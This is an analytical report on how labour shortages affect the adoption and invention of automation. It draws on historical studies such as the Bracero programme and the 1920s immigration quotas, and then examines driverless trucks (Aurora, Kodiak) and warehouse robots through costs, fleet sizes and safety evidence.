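Farm owners lost money too. San found that land values fell in counties that grew the affected crops and remained lower up to 1982, when the data end. Since American farm workers had gained neither pay nor jobs, San concludes that farmers and workers as a group were worse off, though the calculation leaves out any benefit to people outside farming. This is evidence against the claim, made by some companies, that automation is a painless answer to shortages, because a machine can be an employer's best option after losing workers and still be worse than keeping them.

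Danzer and colleagues examine the opposite case, an influx of workers. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to West Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. From 1996 most West German states assigned newcomers to districts by quota, and anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits. Employers' needs therefore had little influence on where people went. During the policy, the newcomers added between 1% and 25% to a region's low-skilled workforce (employed and unemployed).

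The study covers 127 regions and uses a computer program to identify patents for devices that carry out a process on their own. In the version published in 2024, a 10% increase in low-skilled workers reduced automation's share of patents by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. That is about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in a region that averaged 24, while other patents did not fall.

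Large manufacturers accounted for nearly all of the decline, which was clearer for new processes than for new products. These firms were probably inventing for their own factories and had less reason to do so once workers were easier to find. Employment rose, but wages did not change noticeably, which is plausible in a country where unions and employers set most pay collectively. German firms therefore seem to have responded to how easily they could hire rather than to wages.

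The paper also reports that the effect occurred only in tight labour markets, but this is weak evidence that shortages have a special effect. The paper classifies a region as tight if its unemployment rate was above the median, which is the reverse of the usual meaning, and the difference between the two groups of regions is not statistically significant. The study is still good evidence that the supply of workers affects invention, although a fall in patents when workers arrive does not prove an equal rise when they leave.

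In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo find a similar pattern across countries. Those that aged faster installed more industrial robots and produced more automation inventions. Robots cannot have caused the ageing, since a workforce's age depends largely on birth rates decades earlier. But this comparison of countries is not a natural experiment. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing quickly, and they also have large car and electronics industries, which would buy many robots whatever the age of their workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this by comparing areas within the United States, where those that aged faster also had more robot-related activity.

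### When invention fell instead

The strongest evidence against the shortage argument comes from the immigration quotas of the 1920s. Two laws, in 1921 and 1924, cut immigration to the United States from southern and eastern Europe by about 90%. More than 222,000 Italians arrived in 1921, but the final quota for Italy was 3,845 a year. Immigrants tended to settle near people from their own country, so places with large Italian or Polish communities lost far more new workers than places with Scandinavian ones.

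Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025), in *Labor and Invention as Complements*, compare the more affected half of American counties with the rest. Patenting in the more affected counties fell by about 15% relative to its earlier path. Among inventors who already held a patent before the quotas, it fell by 11%. They also follow 373 firms in the advanced industries of the time, such as cars, steel and aircraft. Among these firms, the whole decline came from those with an above-average number of workers per plant.

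Their explanation starts from Ford's assembly line, which greatly reduced the labour needed for each car but divided the work into 7,882 tasks and needed 14,000 workers. Only a company that could hire on that scale could use it. If many of the era's inventions were like this, a smaller supply of workers would have made them less valuable.

The study's main weakness is how it measures the decline. Before the quotas, patenting had been growing faster in the affected counties than elsewhere, and Davison and colleagues assume that this would have continued. The invented figures below, in patents per thousand working-age men, show how much the measured decline depends on that assumption.

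| | 1900s | 1910s | 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected counties | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Other counties | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The affected counties' average rose from 4.5 before the quotas to 5.3 afterwards, but that was 0.7 below the 6.0 they would have reached if their earlier growth had continued. Davison and colleagues find the same pattern in the real data. When they compare levels without controls, the quotas appear to have increased patenting by a statistically significant amount. They argue that this comparison is misleading because the upward trend stopped and then reversed at about the time of the quotas. Their argument is reasonable, but fast growth often slows without any change in the law. The years after the quotas also include the Great Depression, which may have hit industrial counties differently.

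It is also unclear how scarce labour became. *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues) finds that other people moved into the affected cities and completely replaced the missing Europeans. Some were skilled workers born in the United States, and others came from Mexico and Canada, which the quotas did not cover. The earnings of existing US-born workers fell, although a shortage should have raised them. In the data Davison and colleagues use, the low-skilled share of the workforce in affected counties fell by less than one percentage point relative to other counties, so a 15% drop in patenting is a surprisingly large response.

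Some independent evidence supports their explanation, however. James Feigenbaum and colleagues studied the same quotas in a January 2026 working paper, summarised in a Cato Institute research brief. They found that white men born in the United States were less likely to have a job in 1940 if they lived in counties that had relied more on southern and eastern European workers. Feigenbaum and colleagues conclude that the quotas separated workers whose jobs had depended on each other. A city might then have plenty of people but still lack the labourers its factories were designed around.

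San's findings and those of Davison and colleagues can both be right, most likely because they concern different technologies. In Acemoglu's terms, the tomato harvester saved labour, while the assembly line complemented it. The 1920s quotas also affected farms, so this explanation can be checked there. San cites Abramitzky and colleagues, and a study of tractors on the northern Great Plains, among the studies showing that places with fewer low-skilled workers adopted more advanced technology. If these findings are right, the quotas encouraged machinery on farms and discouraged invention in factories.

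Other differences between the two cases may have contributed. Braceros went home after the harvest, whereas European immigrants settled, bought American goods and sometimes became inventors. Losing them meant losing customers as well as workers. The loss of future inventors cannot explain most of the decline, because most of it came from people who had already patented something.

The two studies also count patents differently. San counts every American patent for a lettuce harvester, wherever the inventor lived. Davison and colleagues count patents by the inventor's home county, so if a company moved its engineers from an affected city to an unaffected one, the affected city would show a loss even if the national total stayed the same. The addresses of inventors at 95 companies suggest that some firms did eventually make such moves.

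San's result is more reliable, because patenting for the affected crops was not already following a different trend before the Bracero programme ended. The study of the quotas is still a good reason not to assume that every machine replaces workers as the tomato harvester did. Amazon's warehouses, where the numbers of robots and staff grew together, may be more like Ford's factory than a Californian tomato field.

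### Buying a machine and inventing one

Labour shortages led tomato, cotton and sugar beet growers to buy existing machines, and led employers in the Mississippi valley to do the same more slowly. The evidence on invention is mixed. When workers were scarcer, invention increased in farm machinery and German automation but decreased in American factory towns. The time these responses took also varied widely.

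| Event | Response | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Bracero programme, 1964 | Californian growers bought tomato harvesters | Almost at once |
| End of the Bracero programme, 1964 | Inventors patented harvesting machines | Reached its full size after three to four years and lasted at least 15 |
| Mississippi flood, 1927 | Landowners bought more farm equipment | Not visible in 1930, clear by 1940 |
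| German placement policy, from 1996 | Firms patented less automation | Largest in the fourth year, then faded |
| US immigration quotas, 1921 and 1924 | Large-plant firms shifted to less affected areas | After 1935 |

Californian growers could act quickly because they had a suitable machine and knew the braceros were not coming back, since Congress had voted the year before to end the programme. Early in 1964 the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists was already telling members that mechanisation "must be pushed with all speed". The fast rise in patents suggests that some inventors also had designs nearly ready. San thinks the shortage encouraged these inventors, and that the later patents were for machines nobody would otherwise have developed.

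A local shortage can lead employers to buy machines, but it is less likely to lead anyone to invent them. Hornbeck and Naidu think the 1927 flood was probably too small to encourage new inventions, even though it covered an area larger than several American states. The few dozen counties affected were a small market for a tractor maker. But the end of the Bracero programme affected most of the country's production of some crops, so an inventor could hope to sell to nearly all the growers. The German manufacturers were large enough to invent for themselves, so they did not need outside customers.

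By the same reasoning, a shortage of electricians around a few data-centre sites might lead employers to buy more of the tools already on the market without prompting anyone to develop a wiring robot.

### Trucks, building trades and offices

The driver losses of 2025–26 resemble the end of the Bracero programme. In both cases the government removed foreign workers from an industry that had relied on them, partly, it said, to benefit Americans, and some states lost many more workers than others. Where a driverless truck can serve a route for about the cost of a driver, hauliers should act as the tomato growers did and buy the machines quickly, and drivers' pay should rise less than drivers might hope. On routes that no driverless truck can handle, hauliers are in the position of the lettuce growers, and some freight will not move, which fits the fall in shipments in 2026.

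The main difference is that growers in 1965 had no reason to expect the braceros back, whereas many of the missing drivers may return. Hauliers should therefore be slower to invest in trucks than the growers were to invest in harvesters.

Most work in the building trades is like lettuce picking in that it is harder to mechanize than tomato picking was, so pay has more room to rise than it had for tomato pickers. Contractors also can't switch to a different crop, as farmers did.

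A newer experiment is closer to the situation of small employers today. The US government has used lotteries to allocate H-2B visas, which let firms hire foreign workers for temporary jobs outside farming. Michael Clemens and Ethan Lewis studied the results in 2022, and Davison and colleagues summarise their findings. Firms that won workers invested and produced more than firms that lost, and in most cases did not employ fewer Americans. This evidence deserves a lot of weight because the lottery chose the winners at random. It suggests that many small firms that cannot find workers shrink instead of automating. But investment includes vans and buildings as well as labour-saving machines, so a losing firm could have invested less and still automated some of its work.

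These events are a much poorer guide to how offices respond. None of them removed a group of clerks, brokers or programmers, and San and Danzer et al. both warn against applying their results too widely. San notes that farm technology may be unusually labour-saving. The German study covers the automation of low-skilled manual work in the 1990s and 2000s, before AI could do much office work. A convincing test would need an event that took brokers away from some firms but not others, after suitable software was on the market.

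San concludes that if plentiful labour discourages labour-saving inventions, AI that puts people out of work should weaken the incentive to develop more of it, because employers would have more people to choose from and could pay them less. This would slow the growth of both AI and the unemployment it causes. The effect is plausible for work that displaced people can readily take up, such as packing boxes. It would be weaker where AI costs far less than a worker, because AI would still be cheaper even if pay fell sharply.

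## Records of deployment: driverless trucks

Hauliers who have lost drivers since 2025 are only beginning to be able to buy machines to do the work, as California's tomato growers could in 1965. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, carries freight in driverless trucks on some highway routes in the southern United States. Kodiak, a Californian rival, plans to start on one route by the end of 2026. The trucks seem able to do the driving, but there are far too few of them to replace the drivers who have left.

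### One load from Dallas to Houston

Suppose a shop in Houston orders goods from a warehouse in Dallas, about 240 miles away. Warehouse staff load the trailer and secure the cargo. A local driver takes the trailer to a terminal, a yard near the highway, where technicians couple it to a driverless truck and check the brakes, tyres and lights.

The truck has cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick out lane markings, signs and brake lights. Radar measures distance and speed, and works well in rain and dust. Lidar uses laser light to measure how far away objects are, and Aurora's version also measures how fast they are moving. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the newest version's range at one kilometre. A truck at 65 miles an hour takes about 34 seconds to travel a kilometre and can stop in roughly a sixth of that distance, so it should have time to change lanes well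 before it reaches a stranded car.

Software compares sensor readings with a detailed map to locate the truck. It then tracks nearby vehicles, predicts where each one is going, and compares several paths the truck could take. It picks one and sends commands to the steering, brakes and engine. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the truck can slow down or move over if a van starts to drift into its lane.

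Rare situations, which engineers call edge cases, cause most of the difficulty. Before opening its route from Fort Worth to El Paso, Aurora had to test how its trucks behaved in dust storms, which can cut visibility within moments. According to Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the truck slows down in these conditions. In spring 2026 the company was preparing software for heavier rain and complicated roadworks. Fong expects that AI models that interpret images and language together will eventually help with edge cases, but they still seem too slow to use while driving.

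If the software cannot resolve a situation, the truck contacts a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and might confirm that the truck may cross a solid line to get around a closed lane. In Aurora's system the assistant gives guidance but does not steer, so a delay in the connection should not cause a crash, and one person can look after several trucks.

In Houston, Aurora's truck leaves the highway and drives seven miles on ordinary streets to and from the terminal. A second local driver then takes the trailer to the shop. Aurora wants to skip the terminals where it can. It is preparing to send trucks into three customers' yards, and expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' sites.

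Even a truck that goes from yard to yard leaves people with a good deal of the driver's job:

| Part of the job | Who does it on a driverless route |
|---|---|
| Highway driving | The truck, with remote help |
| Loading, unloading and securing cargo | Staff at each end |
| Inspection before departure | Technicians |
| Fuelling and weigh stations on the way | Aurora began tests in 2026 with a person supervising |
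| Delivery papers and problems with the order | Staff at each end |
| City streets and shop deliveries | Local drivers |
| Flat tyres and breakdowns | Roadside crews |

McLane, which supplies restaurants, uses Aurora's trucks in this way. The president of its restaurant business says McLane's own drivers concentrate on the last mile and remain the people customers deal with. Robots that unload trailers could eventually take over some of the remaining work, but they are a separate technology.

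### Aurora's trucks, miles and losses

Aurora had five driverless trucks at work in October 2025 and expected to have ten by the end of that year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). The operation remained small, judging by its driverless mileage. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total above 250,000 miles in January 2026. It passed 370,000 in April. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports 440,000 by June.

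The trucks that Aurora runs for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week. At that pace, two or three trucks could have covered all the driverless miles between January and June.

An observer rode in the cab for many of those miles because one of Aurora's partners had asked for one. Aurora counts the miles as driverless because its system did the driving. The company planned to stop using observers when it launched its second generation of trucks, based on a model from the manufacturer International. It had promised to launch them in the second quarter of 2026 but did so in late July.

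Aurora then had five months to reach its target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Aurora (2026) repeated the ambition in its second-quarter results, where its chief executive, Chris Urmson, spoke of putting "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year". The financial results for 2026 so far are:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $223 million |
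| Second | $2 million | $270 million |
| Third | $3 million | about $240 million |

The second-quarter figures come from *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Wilder's *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue and a loss of 12 cents a share, which works out to about $240 million.

These results give a rough idea of how many trucks Aurora was running. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $100,000 per truck per quarter. At that rate, revenue of $3 million corresponds to about 30 busy trucks, including any that still had a person supervising. Some new trucks may have started too late in the quarter to earn much, so the fleet could have been larger by the end of September.

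In July Aurora still forecast full-year revenue of $14–16 million. It had earned about $6 million by the end of September, so it needed $8–10 million in the last quarter, around three times as much as in the third. That is possible if most of the new trucks entered service in the autumn. Roush, the company that fits the equipment, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). That is about 20 a week, more than enough to meet the target if Roush reached that rate in time.

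Aurora's largest prospective customer is Hirschbach, an American carrier. In April 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding for Hirschbach to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. The memorandum is a weaker commitment than an order, but Aurora expected to complete the binding contract later in 2026.

### Kodiak and other developers

Kodiak has run trucks without drivers on oilfield roads in Texas, but not yet on public highways. It is building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the truck is safe enough for a particular use. In September Kodiak AI (2026) said the case was 93% ready and that it would launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. The percentage measures progress through Kodiak's own requirements, not the truck's safety, and the remaining 7% may include some of the hardest parts.

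Kodiak's first driverless highway route is to be Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Its trucks were already completing the run without the safety observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak plans to start small, deploying the first such vehicle at the end of the year, according to Hays (2026), in *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*. On 1 December it was still approaching its driverless highway debut, according to Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

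Customers have made deals with Kodiak ahead of the debut. *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that DTL Transport agreed in October to deploy 75 of the company's driverless trucks. Kodiak also started carrying freight between Dallas and Laredo with Charger USA that month, according to *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* (Guthrie, 2026). Observers were presumably on board, since Kodiak had not yet run trucks without them on any highway.

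Several other companies, including Torc and Waabi, are developing similar trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026) reports that Volvo is developing a truck with Aurora's system, plans to build hundreds in 2027, and has started a service with partners in Texas. The Swedish company Einride (2026) reported that its contracted annual recurring revenue had grown from $95 million in June to $167 million in November. But Einride also supplies electric trucks with human drivers, so that growth does not measure demand for driverless ones.

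### Cost per mile

Aurora sells a full service, in which it controls the trucks, insures them and charges for carrying the freight. From 2027 it wants carriers to buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system, as Hirschbach intends to. According to 中财网, Aurora's executives gave target prices of more than $2 a mile for the full service and more than $0.85 for the subscription.

Aurora's forecasts are consistent with the first price. If 200 trucks bring in $80 million a year, each brings in $400,000, which is 200,000 miles at $2 a mile. The subscription price is harder to check, because a wide range of prices would fit Aurora's forecast that the Hirschbach agreement will bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A price of $0.85 a mile fits, since 500 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would bring in $85 million a year, or $425 million over five years.

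The American Transportation Research Institute, ATA's research arm, put the cost of a driver in 2024 at about 80 cents a mile in wages and 20 cents in benefits. A subscription at 85 cents a mile would save 15 cents a mile, or $15,000 a year on a truck that drives 100,000 miles. Drivers' pay has risen since 2024, which makes the saving larger. However, Aurora's prices are minimum targets, and the carrier must also pay for a more expensive truck.

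The saving disappears quickly if the carrier has to pay for extra local driving. For example, it might pay local drivers $70 in total to take a trailer to one terminal and collect it from the other, which the long-distance driver would otherwise have done as part of the trip.

| Trip | Driver at $1 a mile | Subscription plus local drivers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 miles | $240 | $274 | −$34 |
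| 1,000 miles | $1,000 | $920 | $80 |

On these numbers, a driverless truck is cheaper only on trips longer than about 470 miles. Dallas to Houston is shorter than that, so although the route is convenient for proving the technology, it is a poor one for saving on wages unless the truck can drive into the customer's yard. Aurora's plans to drive into customers' yards therefore matter more to their costs than the small share of the trip involved would suggest.

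The longer hours a driverless truck can work are potentially worth more than the saving on wages. Because people get tired, federal rules let them drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off, and also cap their weekly hours on duty. These limits leave a truck with one driver parked for more than half the day. A long-distance driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year. Aurora converts the Werner trucks' weekly mileage to more than 225,000 miles a year, though 4,000 miles a week comes to only 208,000, and both figures assume that the truck works every week.

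Suppose a truck and trailer cost $40,000 a year to own. Driving them 200,000 miles a year instead of 100,000 would cut that cost from 40 cents a mile to 20. The total saving would then be 35 cents a mile, and the carrier would gain $14 on the 240-mile trip instead of losing $34, and $280 on the 1,000-mile trip.

This calculation overstates the gain because it assumes that a truck driven twice as far each year will last just as many years. Aurora designed its new equipment to last a million miles, which is five years at 200,000 miles a year. If the truck itself also wears out by the mile, most of the 20-cent gain disappears. The carrier still gets its money back sooner and can move urgent freight faster, though it can already move freight faster by paying a second driver to drive while the first sleeps.

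The recent rise in freight rates has made the full service much more competitive. If customers pay for fuel on top of Aurora's price of $2 a mile, the total is $2.75 at the second-quarter 2026 fuel cost of 75 cents a mile. That is roughly 30 cents below the average contract and spot rates in that quarter. A year earlier, the contract rate was about $2.53 and the spot rate about $2.14, so Aurora's price would have been well above the spot rate and probably no lower than the contract rate. The driver shortage therefore strengthens the case for buying the service, as the theory of labour-saving technology predicts, though the gain would shrink if freight rates fell.

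### How many drivers' work

A truck that covers 200,000 miles a year does about as much highway driving as two people. The table applies this ratio to the fleets and orders described above, on the assumption that Kodiak's trucks would cover as many miles a year as Aurora's.

| Trucks | Number | Drivers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from Aurora's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 30 | 60 |
| DTL Transport's agreement with Kodiak | 75 | 150 |
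| Aurora's target for the end of 2026 | 200 | 400 |
| Hirschbach's memorandum with Aurora | 500 | 1,000 |
| Roush's planned yearly production | 1,000 | 2,000 |

States had revoked more than 28,000 immigrant drivers' licences by May 2026. If Aurora reaches its target, its trucks will do the work of about 400 drivers, equal to 1.4% of the revoked licences and one in 5,000 of the country's roughly two million heavy-truck drivers. Replacing all 28,000 drivers would take 14,000 trucks, or 14 years of production at Roush's planned rate. These comparisons overstate the labour the trucks save, because they count only highway driving and leave out the local drivers and technicians who do the rest of the job.

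Production could grow much faster from late 2027. AUMOVIO, a vehicle parts supplier, is expanding a factory in Texas to make a third generation of Aurora's equipment, intended for tens of thousands of trucks. In October 2026 Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level, which suggests steady growth in 2027 and no sudden change in the supply of drivers. If the late-2026 level is the $80 million rate, revenue would reach $200 million. At $2 a mile, that is 100 million miles, or the work of 1,000 drivers.

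### State and federal rules

Robotaxis can operate within a single city, but long-distance trucks have to cross state lines, and the United States has no national framework for driverless vehicles. Companies therefore started in states with permissive laws, especially Texas and Arizona. Fong considers the differences between state laws one of the main reasons trucks have lagged behind Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in ten American metropolitan areas.

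On 28 April 2026, California lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In August it issued the first permits for these tests, to Aurora and Kodiak. Both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, and they may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless the truck is taking a direct route. Driverless freight from the ports and warehouses of southern California to Texas is therefore still some way off.

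On 5 August the Californian branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, asked a court to repeal the new rules. It argues that the state failed to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. A union victory could delay the trucks without settling whether they are safe, since the state could do the missing studies and reissue the rules.

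A federal rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder of a highway to get out and place warning triangles behind it. This was a serious obstacle for driverless trucks, which have nobody on board to place them. The Transportation Department now lets companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed a national framework that would override state laws. His proposal became part of the Build America 250 Act, a large transport bill that was still going through Congress at the end of September. If it becomes law, developers will be able to plan coast-to-coast routes without negotiating with every state, and opponents in states such as California would lose much of their power to stop them.

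### How strong the safety evidence is

By April 2026 Aurora had recorded no collisions that it attributed to its system in more than 370,000 driverless miles. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of safety. American trucks have roughly 500,000 police-reported crashes a year over about 330 billion miles, or 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet with human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering 370,000 miles without a police-reported crash. Aurora's record also leaves out collisions that it blames on others.

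Deaths are much rarer, so measuring them takes far more driving. According to Fong, crashes involving trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year, or about one for every 66 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in N trials probably has a true rate below 3/N. A company would therefore need about 200 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks cause fewer deaths per mile than average. Aurora's planned fleet of 200 trucks would take five years to cover that distance. Highways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a fair comparison would require even more miles.

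Aurora has driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, including supervised trips, and simulations and track tests add evidence. But a safety driver may have prevented crashes on the supervised trips. Kodiak's runs to Houston without a takeover are similarly limited, because they show only that the observer saw no need to act on those days. Outsiders also depend heavily on what each company chooses to release. Kodiak published a voluntary safety self-assessment in December, according to *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026).

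Fong mainly objects that the companies treat safety as a technical question of whether their sensors outperform a human driver. Fong thinks safe roads depend on regulation backed by social investment. Many small carriers break basic rules, and the Supreme Court recently ruled that the brokers who hire them can be liable for their crashes. C.H. Robinson, the largest broker, lost a $604 million case. Stricter enforcement and liability could improve the behaviour of the whole industry, whereas even 200 driverless trucks would cover only about one in every 8,000 miles that American trucks drive.

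The companies have a good answer for their own trucks, because a machine does not get tired, drink or falsify its working hours, all of which cause crashes. But the carriers with the worst records are probably the least able to buy driverless trucks. These trucks also need the regulation Fong wants, because someone other than the manufacturer should check the safety case before the observer leaves the cab.

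### Shortage or feasibility

Driverless-truck companies appeared in the second half of the 2010s, decades after the first complaints of a driver shortage but soon after Google had shown what self-driving cars could do. Urmson had led Google's project, and Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, had also worked on it. Aurora started with cars and later gave priority to trucks. This history suggests that engineers already had the technology and were looking for the best place to use it.

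Paxton gives both explanations. Carriers struggle to hire drivers, and the task looks well defined because the truck mostly follows a known route along a highway. The second fits the timing better. Many driverless truck companies failed in the early 2020s, just as ATA was reporting a record driver shortage, which suggests that scarcity alone was not enough to make a product succeed.

The size of the existing market was probably a stronger attraction than the vacancies. Aurora estimates that traffic on the routes it could serve will total 60 billion vehicle miles a year by 2028. Even if ATA was right that the industry was short of 78,000 drivers in 2022, those drivers would have driven about 7.8 billion miles a year, equal to 13% of that total.

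Trucking could be an exception to the rule that developers cannot earn enough from filling vacant jobs alone. Aurora spends about $770 million a year on research and administration, excluding stock compensation. If it kept half of a subscription fee of $0.85 per mile after paying for equipment and support, each truck would contribute $85,000 a year, and about 9,000 trucks would cover that spending. Those trucks would do the work of 18,000 drivers, less than a quarter of ATA's estimate of the driver shortage. But Aurora would also have to recover some $5.4 billion in accumulated losses, and other companies are competing for the same customers.

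There is less evidence that the present squeeze has changed what the companies do. Aurora was already planning its Dallas–Laredo route in October 2025, before freight rates rose sharply. By February 2026 it had set a target of 200 trucks, and it had not changed that target by July, after the rise in spot rates. It seems to have had more customers than trucks, so extra demand could not quickly put more trucks on the road. Investors were not obviously counting on the squeeze either. After Aurora's October results, three brokers cut their price targets, and by 5 November the shares traded at about $4, well below their recent average.

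Orders have grown, however. Hirschbach's memorandum, DTL's agreement and Charger's route all came after drivers had started to leave and rates had begun to rise. These pressures may have helped persuade the carriers, but driverless trucks also became more credible over the same months, as Aurora opened routes and California changed its rules. Texas, where most of the activity is, has both permissive laws and a severe loss of drivers, so comparing it with other states would not separate the two causes.

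Hirschbach's chief executive, Richard Stocking, gave other reasons for buying the trucks. He cited round-the-clock service and growth, and said the trucks would take the longer, less desirable routes and give drivers more flexibility. That sounds more like a response to turnover than to a lack of drivers, although a carrier has an interest in reassuring its staff. The trucks are due in 2027 and 2028, when many of the missing drivers may have returned. If freight rates have fallen by then and Hirschbach still takes all 500, the shortage was probably not its main reason for buying.

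## Tests and deployments of robots in warehouses and building work

People still have to unload driverless trucks, and in most warehouses they also do much of the work after that. Robots carry and sort goods in the largest warehouses, but they have trouble picking up unfamiliar objects. On building sites, robots do a few repetitive jobs, mostly in large new buildings, and no robot on sale can rewire an old house.

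### One parcel's route through a warehouse

At most warehouses, workers unload cartons from trailers by hand. The work is hot and heavy, and robots have started to take it over. Boston Dynamics makes one called Stretch, which has a wheeled base and a long arm with suction cups. In May 2025, DHL, which runs warehouses for other companies, agreed to take 1,000 more Stretch robots and said the robot could unload up to 700 cartons an hour. Cartons suit a robot because they have flat faces and similar shapes.

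A worker then opens the cartons and puts each item into a compartment of a tall shelf unit. A low, wheeled robot slides under the unit, lifts it and parks it among thousands of others. When a customer orders a potato peeler, a robot brings the right unit to another worker, who takes the peeler out. Amazon acquired this technology when it bought Kiva. Pickers no longer have to walk miles each day to reach the shelves, but they still pick the items themselves.

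Machines do more of the work once an item is packaged. In more than 20 of its American warehouses, Amazon has installed a total of more than 120 machines that make custom packages, and a robotic arm called Robin sorts finished packages on their way to the dock. Another robot, Proteus, moves goods around the floor. In June, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) described an upgrade that lets staff instruct the robot in ordinary language.

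| Step | Who does it in a highly automated warehouse |
|---|---|
| Unloading the trailer | Mostly people, with robots starting on cartons |
| Putting items on shelves | Mostly people |
| Storing and moving the shelves | Robots |
| Picking single items | Mostly people, with robot arms starting on easier items |
| Packing | Machines for some orders, people for the rest |
| Sorting packages | Robots and conveyors |
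| Spills, damaged goods and breakdowns | People |

Picking is hard for robots because items are jumbled together in storage compartments. A peeler, for example, may lie under a bag of rice, in clear plastic that cameras have trouble detecting, and the arm has to pull it out without dragging the rice along. According to literature reviewed at MIT in *The Future of Warehousing* (Lavia, 2025), the accuracy of robot arms has risen from 60–70% in 2019 to 80–90%. At 90%, an arm that makes 300 attempts an hour would still fail 30 times an hour.

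Even Amazon has trouble getting robotic arms to work in daily use. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms. According to a note dated 25 February 2026 in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), the company no longer uses the system in operations but is keeping the underlying technology. Its withdrawal within about four months is a good reason to wait for deployment records before relying on a launch announcement.

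### Amazon's fleet and its hiring plans

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and more than 1.5 million employees worldwide, according to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that the fleet may be as large as 1.5 million. Comparing the number of robots with the number of employees is not very informative, because a robot that carries shelves does only part of a worker's job.

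In October 2025 the New York Times published details from internal Amazon documents, which Fortune (2025) summarised. The company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and aimed to automate 75% of operations. Amazon also expected to save $12.6 billion in labour costs between 2025 and 2027, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*.

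By a rough calculation, pay alone could account for nearly all of the $12.6 billion Amazon was trying to save. If the avoided jobs build up evenly from zero to 160,000 over the three years, they average 80,000, or 240,000 years of work in total. The saving is then $52,500 for each year of work. Non-managerial warehouse staff earned an average of $25.37 an hour in January 2026, or about $52,800 a year. Since the saving could be explained without any gain from filling posts that would otherwise stand empty, the planners seem to have assumed that Amazon could hire these people but preferred not to.

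In 2022 the news site Recode published an internal memo from 2021 in which Amazon staff warned that the company could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024. Amazon was losing workers so fast that it was using up the local supply. But it kept hiring through 2024, and higher pay was among the remedies it considered, so the memo is best read as a warning about turnover.

The 1,000 robots at Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, cut the number of staff it needed by 25% in 2024, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach half in 2026, according to the research firm EMARKETER. The company planned to copy the design at about 40 more sites by the end of 2027. Executives told the board that they could keep the American workforce at about its present size while sales doubled by 2033, instead of adding more than 600,000 people.

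Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view and that it was hiring 250,000 people for the holidays. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) in November that a highly automated warehouse could still employ a thousand people or more, because higher volume creates more errors for people to fix. That may be true of a single building, but the building could also use far fewer workers per parcel. The plans also weaken the argument Shelton made from Amazon's past hiring in his Senate testimony, because a company that added both robots and people for 13 years could then add only robots.

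According to Silicon Canals, the number of packages per Amazon worker rose from about 175 in 2016 to nearly 3,870 in 2025, and the average warehouse had 670 workers in 2025, the fewest in 16 years. Robots alone do not explain the 22-fold rise in packages per worker, because Amazon also took over much of its own delivery in those years and began to handle packages that outside carriers used to handle. It also opened many small delivery stations, which would lower the average number of workers per site even without robots.

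### Injuries, pace and the people who remain

In 2024 American warehouse work caused 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 2.2 in construction and 2.6 across all jobs, according to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school. If robots made the job safer, they could ease a shortage without replacing anyone, because fewer workers would leave.

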